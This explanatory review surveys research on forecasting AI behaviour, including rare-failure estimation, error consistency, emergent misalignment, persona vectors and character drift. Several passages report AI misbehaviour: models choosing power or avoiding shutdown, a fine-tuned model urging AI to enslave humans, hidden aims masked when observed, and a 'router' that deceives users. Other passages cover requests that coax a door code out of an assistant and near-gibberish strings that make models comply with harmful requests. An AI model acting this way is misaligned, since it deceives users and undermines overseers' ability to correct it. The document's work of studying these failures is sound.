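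Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75% in July 2026. But the scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

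All of these forecasts are about the best system available at some date. They would not help an owner decide whether to give a particular system a particular job. A model that scores 94% on a test gets 6% of the questions wrong, and nobody can work out from the score which ones.

### Predicting success on a single task

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) predict success on individual questions by rating what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. They used the language model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings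 agreed well with those of five people.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. One small DeepSeek model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three kinds of reasoning. It got 90.5% of a school maths benchmark right, where typical questions are at level 2 or below on these scales, but 13.3% of a benchmark of olympiad problems, which are around level 4 and sometimes 5. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so this difference in difficulty explains how one study can conclude that a model reasons well and another that it can't.

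The researchers trained a separate program on each model's past results to predict its chance of success from a question's demand ratings. They measured accuracy as how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would using the model's average score as the chance of success for every question. They compared this method with two others that used the text of the question instead of the demand ratings.

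| What the prediction uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A small language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A numerical summary of the words in the question | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The predicted probabilities were also reliable. When the demand-based program gave a 70% chance of success, the model succeeded close to 70% of the time. Predicted and actual success rates differed by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

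Predictive accuracy fell most for the reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. For GPT-4o, it dropped from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for OpenAI's o1, which got 84% of all the questions right, it dropped from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since a program can't learn where a model fails if the model rarely does. That problem must be worse for the much stronger models of late 2026. The method also predicts only whether a system will succeed, not how it will fail. For example, it might predict that a robot has a 20% chance of failing at the washing-up, but not whether the robot would leave a plate dirty or break it.

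The small language model in the table, which predicts another model's performance, did as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks but less well on new ones, which suggests that it had partly learned quirks of the questions. A model can also predict itself. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own answers did better than a different model trained on the same answers, although only on short, simple tasks. In the *Nature* version of their paper (April 2026), Zhou and colleagues write that a model's own estimates of its uncertainty are no better than those of an outside program. The model also has to be run to produce its own estimates, so they may arrive too late to help someone choose a model.

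### Behaviour too rare to appear in tests

A test of 1,000 questions will probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers, but a popular chatbot may give that many answers in minutes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks by measuring how close each test question comes to producing the behaviour.

Suppose a home assistant must never reveal the code for the front door, and its developer has 1,000 differently worded requests for the code. None of them works on the first try. The forecast takes four steps:

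1. Estimate the chance p that each request gets the code out of the assistant. The developer can ask the same thing many times, or calculate the chance of one particular reply from the probabilities the model gives to each word.
2. Rank the requests by p. Say that one request in 100 has a chance of at least 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest request of all has a chance of 1 in 1,000.
3. Convert each chance to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and plot the scores of the ten riskiest requests against the logarithm of how rare such a request is. For many kinds of data, the extreme values fall close to a straight line on this plot.
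4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in real use.

The straight line means that, if p is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Here the exponent goes from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75.

| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance for the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
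| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

The total risk across all users can be high even if no single request is very dangerous. If 100,000 people each make a request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting the code, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, mostly by calculating the chance of one specific harmful reply. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings, which included much smaller samples, it was that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

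They also forecast whether a model would choose to gain power or avoid being switched off when given different instructions about its role. The average error was about five percentage points. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and a model might act differently when it has real tools.

The forecasts are based on just ten requests, so an unlucky sample can make them wrong. They also depend on real users asking the same kinds of things as the testers. This is least likely for people trying to get the code, because they will change their approach when it fails. Someone also has to decide which behaviour to look for.

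### Consistent errors and random errors

How often a system fails is a different question from whether its failures have anything in common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a system's errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a robot has to put a cup in the middle of a shelf, and it puts the cup 2 cm too far right half the time and 4 cm too far right the other half. Its average position is 3 cm off, so bias² is 9. The cup is always 1 cm from that average, so the variance is 1 and the total error is 10. A second robot puts the cup 3 cm too far left or 5 cm too far right, equally often. Its average is only 1 cm off, so bias² is 1, but the cup is always 4 cm from that average. The variance is therefore 16 and the total error is 17. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" for the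 share of the error that comes from variance, which is 10% for the first robot and 94% for the second. Anyone who has watched the first robot can predict that it will next put the cup about 3 cm too far right, but the second robot could miss on either side.

The study ran each question at least 30 times on the same trained model, so the variance is between runs of one system. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. On all the tasks, errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

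Long reasoning may just be a sign of a hard question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had more random errors than the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

On easy questions, errors became less random as Qwen3 models got larger. On the hardest questions, they stayed as random or became more so, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

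Averaging several answers reduces the random part of the error but not the bias. The average of ten answers has about a tenth of the variance of one. This works for exam questions, but a robot carrying a glass can't average ten attempts, because it may drop the glass on the first.

### What random errors say about goals

These results are evidence against the view that a capable AI would steadily pursue one wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents, such as an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry. If they are right, knowing a system's goal helps people predict its successes much more than its failures. People could still estimate how often it fails, as insurers estimate how often houses catch fire.

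However, all of these tasks had a clear right answer. If developers train a system towards the wrong target, it may pursue that target very consistently. Hägele and colleagues expect this kind of error to dominate as systems improve, so they want more research on badly chosen training goals.

In the forum post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objects that the random share of the error doesn't measure how large the error is. One robot might put 200 cups in every 1,000 in the same wrong cupboard, while another loses two in every 1,000 at random. The second robot's errors are more "incoherent", but it is much better at pursuing its goal. RobertM also argues that the paper gave too much weight to the few cases in which larger models' errors were more random, since in most experiments randomness fell or stayed the same as models grew.

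In the comments, members of the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. They revised the paper and its summary. They stood by the finding about longer tasks and the weaker claim that making models larger does not reliably make their errors more consistent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the finding about length. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain can justify almost any of them. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The correlation would be just as useful to a forecaster, but weaker evidence about how AI systems work.

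A system with hidden aims is the hardest case. One of the researchers replied that such a system's errors would show bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. Tests would reveal that bias only if they included a situation in which the system acts on those aims. If it behaves well whenever it might be observed, its few remaining errors could look random.

The models in this study also date from the summer of 2025, and companies have since worked hard on longer tasks. According to Todd, AI could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by April 2026. This shows that total error has fallen, but the remaining errors could still be mostly random. An agent can pursue its goal reliably on a three-hour job but behave erratically on one that takes a month.

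### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports the clearest recent failure to predict a model's behaviour. The researchers gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or the future of AI. Afterwards, when asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did.

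Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. None of the forecasting methods above would have helped much. The problem was not visible in the original model's answers, and a developer who had trained a model to write bad code would have had little reason to test its views on humanity.

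The first clue to the cause came from a comparison experiment in which the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on the same code then had almost no such effect. The model had evidently generalised from what the assistant seemed to be doing to the user, rather than from the code itself. Researchers at OpenAI later found a pattern of internal activity, typical of morally dubious characters in ordinary text, that grew stronger during this training. They could make a model's answers better or worse by weakening or strengthening the pattern, and training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the damage. Other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, so the effect isn't limited to code.

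The case also shows a weakness in the split between consistent and random errors. Suppose a model gives a malicious answer to a particular question one time in five. If a malicious answer is scored as 1 and a decent one as 0, bias² is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so 80% of the error counts as random. Yet the malicious answers share an obvious theme, which would matter a great deal to anyone affected by the model.

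The damage is uneven, and a model may answer one question terribly and another well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the internal activity a question produced before the narrow training partly predicted how well aligned the model's answers to it would be afterwards. The training also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training examples and for unrelated questions, which helps explain how training on one could affect the other. None of the training schedules they tried clearly taught the narrow task without the broad damage.

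A developer could use such signals to decide which questions to check first after a new round of training. But the predictor presumably has to learn from models that have already failed, so it would be most useful for catching known kinds of failure.

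## How much individual systems differ, and how far training shapes them

Training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code changed its character while its design stayed the same. This fits Bieger, Thórisson and Wang's argument in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015) that an adaptive system's behaviour depends on its later experience as well as its initial design. They concluded that nobody can predict what such a system will do over the medium or long term, even with its full source code.

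In a trained network, the code mostly specifies how to adjust and use the weights, which hold what the network has learned. Two robots could therefore run the same code and behave very differently. This argument against predictability is strongest for a system that keeps learning after its release, because its weights will depend on inputs nobody has seen yet. Even then, the argument doesn't rule out forecasting outcomes or setting fixed limits, such as a maximum speed.

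### Raising an AI

Wang had already argued that education offers a better hope of safety than guarantees do. *Safe Baby AGI* predicts that the first general AI will start with little knowledge, like a baby. Its caretakers could watch for signs that it was rapidly improving itself, acquiring resources or learning harmful skills, and let it develop only as far as they felt comfortable. They could also teach it peaceful ways of reaching its goals, since a system is unlikely to consider using skills it doesn't have.

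Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, also doubt that friendliness can be guaranteed and look for ways to make it more likely. They want teaching to follow the learner's stage of development, because a system that hasn't learned to share would gain little from a lecture on justice. Teachers should explain their rewards and reproaches, and the system should be able to watch them follow their own rules. Because people often drop goals or pursue several that conflict, Goertzel and Pitt would depart from the human pattern here and give an AI a few explicit, stable top goals from which it would derive the others.

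They also suggest slowing the early stages of self-improvement, keeping people involved in it, and building a community of AIs that could correct a member that went wrong. They admit that this community would be little help if one member suddenly became far more capable than the rest, or if every member had the same fault.

Both papers offer proposals rather than experiments, and language models develop differently from the baby the papers describe. A language model learns about fraud and warfare from the same text from which it learns grammar, before anyone trains it to behave well. Its developers therefore can't rely on it lacking harmful skills and have to influence which skills it uses.

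### Training the same model twice

It is easier to judge how training shapes a system if we know how much systems differ when they are trained the same way. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examines ten training runs at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same collection of text, and runs of the same size differed only in their random seed.

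Models of the same size usually got about the same share of test questions right, but they often got different questions right. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was about 0.5 by the end of training. If chance agreement is 25%, as for random guesses among four options, a kappa of 0.5 means the two models gave the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

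Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training. Both were among the ten runs of the largest model, so a bad run wasn't especially rare at that size. These models are tiny by current standards and often wrong, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. By contrast, two models that each answer 95% of questions correctly must agree on at least 90% of the questions.

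Some abilities vary much more between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the results fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that hadn't. An average is misleading in such a case. If 30 of 100 household robots learn to fold shirts and the rest never do, the average success rate of 30% describes none of them.

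Zhao and colleagues found the same split in Qwen2.5, a family of ordinary language models. Training a large model many times costs too much, so they replaced the last part of a finished model with random weights and trained it again, 80 times for each mixture of data. When 10% of the data came from a multiple-choice exam, some copies of the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the gap mostly reflects whether a copy had learned to answer in the right format. With more than 20% exam data, all 80 copies scored about 25% or higher. All 80 copies of a model three times the size reached that level with only 10%.

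This is relevant to the sudden jumps in ability that make new models hard to forecast. All-or-nothing scoring can produce such jumps, but here the two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. So a jump can be real even though the model size at which it occurs is partly luck. As models grow, the chance of learning the skill rises gradually, but a developer who trains one model at each size sees only whether that model happened to learn it. Chance probably matters most for abilities that a model is only just able to learn, which are also the ones people most want to forecast.

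### Whether networks come to represent the world alike

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is right, two general AIs built by different companies might have much the same world model.

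To test whether two networks represent items in similar ways, researchers give one a set of pictures and the other the matching captions. A local measure checks whether the same items are neighbours in both networks. For example, if the picture of a mug is closest to those of a cup and a jug in one network, it checks whether the mug's caption is closest to the captions for the cup and jug in the other. A global measure compares the whole arrangement of items.

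*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger networks can look more alike than they are. Global similarity measures give unrelated networks a score above zero, and that score rises with the number of activations in each layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. The number of layer pairs that could match by chance rises from 144 for two 12-layer networks to 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

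The correction shuffles the captions so that each picture is paired with a random caption, and repeats the comparison many times. It counts only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produce. After this correction, most of the global convergence disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

That leaves the original hypothesis open, because correcting for the best match among layers can itself remove the global trend, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle*. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

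Two systems with similar representations can still behave differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they represented their inputs similarly but reasoned about them differently. Their representations were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. On one global measure of similarity, networks with random weights scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Much of the resemblance must therefore come from the networks' shared design rather than from what they learned about the world.

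### Similar answers from different models

Comparing outputs is a more direct way to see how much systems differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They reported detailed results for 25 of the models, with 50 answers from each model to each request. They used a separate program to convert every answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as the maximum.

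In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about wealth and self-help.

Jiang and colleagues' baseline for these numbers was answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But nobody had put the same requests to people, so the study can't show that models are more alike than human writers.

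In the best-known example from the original study, Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of metaphors about time, one about rivers and the other about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 more recent models and found that 80.5% compared time to a river, while the rest used many less common images. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they had chosen in advance. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so a user can get other metaphors from a model that nearly always writes about rivers.

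### Measuring a model's character

Many researchers have given language models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure personality, but the results are hard to interpret. Models tend to agree with whatever statement they are given and to choose answers that make them look good, and their replies can change with the order of the options. Their answers also don't group into the same traits as human answers, so a score for "extraversion" may not measure a single trait.

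For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new questionnaire items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, and each model's profile was very stable from run to run. Contreras then had 151 people rate the models' behavior on ordinary requests.

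The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with ratings by other language models, so the models differed in ways that observers could detect. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Only wordiness showed much sign of a match, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that could be chance.

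Two other studies help explain the gap. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found stark mismatches between self-description and behaviour in 25 models, but notes that a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the self-description was wrong. A model may generally recommend considering the other person's view and still advise against doing so when that view is harmful. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), a detailed questionnaire can predict a model's behaviour in the same session about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs. In a separate session, the questionnaire no longer predicted sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but still predicted honesty.

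So a model's consistent answers to a questionnaire may show little beyond how it answers questionnaires. Betley and colleagues found that models just trained to take risks do describe themselves as bold, but that training deliberately created a strong tendency. For ordinary differences between models, observing their behavior is safer than relying on their self-descriptions.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) did this with requests in which two good principles conflict. In one, a user has 30 minutes to get the board a paragraph saying that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, and wants no caveats. The researchers gave over 300,000 such requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each principle.

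At least two models differed substantially on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini to favour emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to favour efficiency. Models from the same company also disagreed with each other on thousands of requests. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult for the models, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models differ in everyday use.

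### How developers shape character

Some of that disagreement comes from the constitutions, or model specifications, that developers write to set out how a model should behave. During training, another language model can judge answers against the document, and the answers that comply are reinforced. When the document's principles conflict or its wording is vague, the judgments are inconsistent, and training reinforces conflicting behavior.

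Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five broke it on 0.7% of the requests where they gave similar answers, and on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the specification, it may allow no acceptable answer, and the researchers did find principles that contradict each other. Better training can't fix such contradictions, because someone has to decide which principle takes priority.

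A second method works on a model's activations. Chen and colleagues, in work with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one. For carelessness in a household assistant, the steps would be:

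1. Write one instruction that asks for careless answers and another that asks for careful ones.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under each instruction.
3. Have a second model score every answer for the trait and for making sense, and discard those that fail on either.
4. Average the activations at one layer over all the remaining careless answers, and do the same for the careful ones.
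5. Subtract the second average from the first.

In symbols, v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻, where h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ are the two averages. Whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as the subject of the questions, largely cancels out. To make the model more careless, researchers add the vector to its activations as it writes:

h ← h + cμ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, μ is the usual size of the activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. A negative c makes the model more careful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this can suppress a trait that training introduced by accident, without retraining the model. Developers can also measure how far activations point along v to detect a change in the model's character during training, or to find the training examples that would cause one.

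Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for four such traits in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They checked 17 points in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though humour had barely emerged by the end. The earliest directions were rather different from the final ones, but they could still make the finished assistant more malicious or more sycophantic. Later training had weakened those traits without removing the directions. A model with a direction for a trait can express that trait, but it may not usually do so.

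If character forms so early, developers might do better to start shaping it then. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried this by including a desired character in the training text from the start. After pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training, when developers train a model to act as an assistant.

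### Training as the selection of a persona

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for much of this. To predict text written by and about millions of people, a network has to learn to simulate many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Knowing what kind of character an AI assistant is playing should therefore help predict what it will do.

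Training on secretly insecure code made GPT-4o malicious, while training on insecure code that the user had asked for had almost no such effect. This may be because only the first is evidence that the Assistant has a bad character. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

Researchers trained one model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave its goal as making paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous AI goal. Nothing in its post-training would plausibly have rewarded that answer, but the goal is common in stories about AI.

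Behaviour unlike that of any person, fictional character or AI in the training text would count against the account. Possible examples include models claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 calling 3 + 5 = 8 correct, then incorrect, then correct again. Strings of near-gibberish can also make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues reply that these are failures of execution, as when an author writes a character badly.

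The reply is reasonable in each case, but it could be used to explain away almost any failure. The account would be easier to test if its supporters said in advance which failures they would not blame on bad writing. The account also came after the insecure-code results, and correctly predicting new results would be stronger evidence for it than explaining old ones.

A further question is whether anything besides the character pursues goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views, including these:

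| View | What pursues goals | Is it enough to know the Assistant's character? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | only the characters the network simulates | yes |
| Router | the characters, and a simple mechanism that chooses between them | not always |
| Masked creature | the network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own ends | no |

In one example, a network has learned two characters, one of whom knows nothing after 2020. Developers train the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn a router that switches to the ignorant character whenever those Olympics come up, so the system would deceive its user even though neither character ever lies.

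One experiment counts against the simplest version of the first view. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless task, for heads, and a harmful one, for tails. Although the model was completing the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, the same network wrote each about half the time. The Assistant's preferences evidently also affected what the model wrote as the user, which fits several of the views. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right, and expect that much more post-training could produce goals that don't belong to any character.

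If they are broadly right, today's assistants resemble people because they learned from human text. That doesn't support the claim that any general intelligence must have a humanlike self. A system that learned mainly by trial and error in a factory might have nothing like the Assistant in it.

### How far a trained character drifts

A character that training has selected may not last through a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and recorded their activations. They then found the direction from the average role to each model's usual character. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to that character.

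The researchers tested three models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. The tested models stayed in their usual character when the subject was coding or writing. All three drifted from it when a user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature, regardless of which model played the user. In separate tests, models further from their usual character gave harmful answers more often, but the role also mattered. Models playing a demon gave harmful answers more often than models playing an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the usual character.

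The latest message predicted a model's position much better than it predicted the change from the previous turn. Drift is therefore more a response to the latest message than a gradual effect of a long conversation, and a practical question would probably bring the model most of the way back. But fifteen turns is short compared with an agent's job lasting several days or one person's use over months.

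Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy that they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed on it. If τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula moves the model up by 2. If the model is already above 5, the formula changes nothing. In two of the models, this method reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a dangerous role by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The method keeps a model near its usual character, so it helps only if that character is good.

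### Copies compared with people

Two copies of a released model are more alike than any two people. Identical twins have nearly the same genes but learn separately, whereas copies share everything the model learned before its release. They differ only in what happens afterwards, such as the conversation, any stored notes and the chance involved in choosing each word. These differences can still matter a good deal, since one copy may keep its usual character while fixing a program when another, at the same moment, has drifted far from that character in a conversation about loneliness.

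Identical weights make forecasting easier because the result of testing one copy applies to every copy in the same circumstances, whereas an employer has to interview each human applicant. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a robot misjudges one glass door in ten. If three robots erred independently and took a majority vote, they would be wrong about 2.8% of the time. If every copy misjudges the same doors, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single robot. A faulty update could also reach every household on the same day, while a thousand human cleaners would be unlikely to pick up the same bad habit overnight.

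A model from another company gives a better second opinion, as long as it makes different mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification, each pair agreed about 70% of the time. The models often disagreed because they read the same principle differently, and such disagreements can at least alert a person to look more closely. But if all three misread a principle in the same way, their agreement will look like confirmation.
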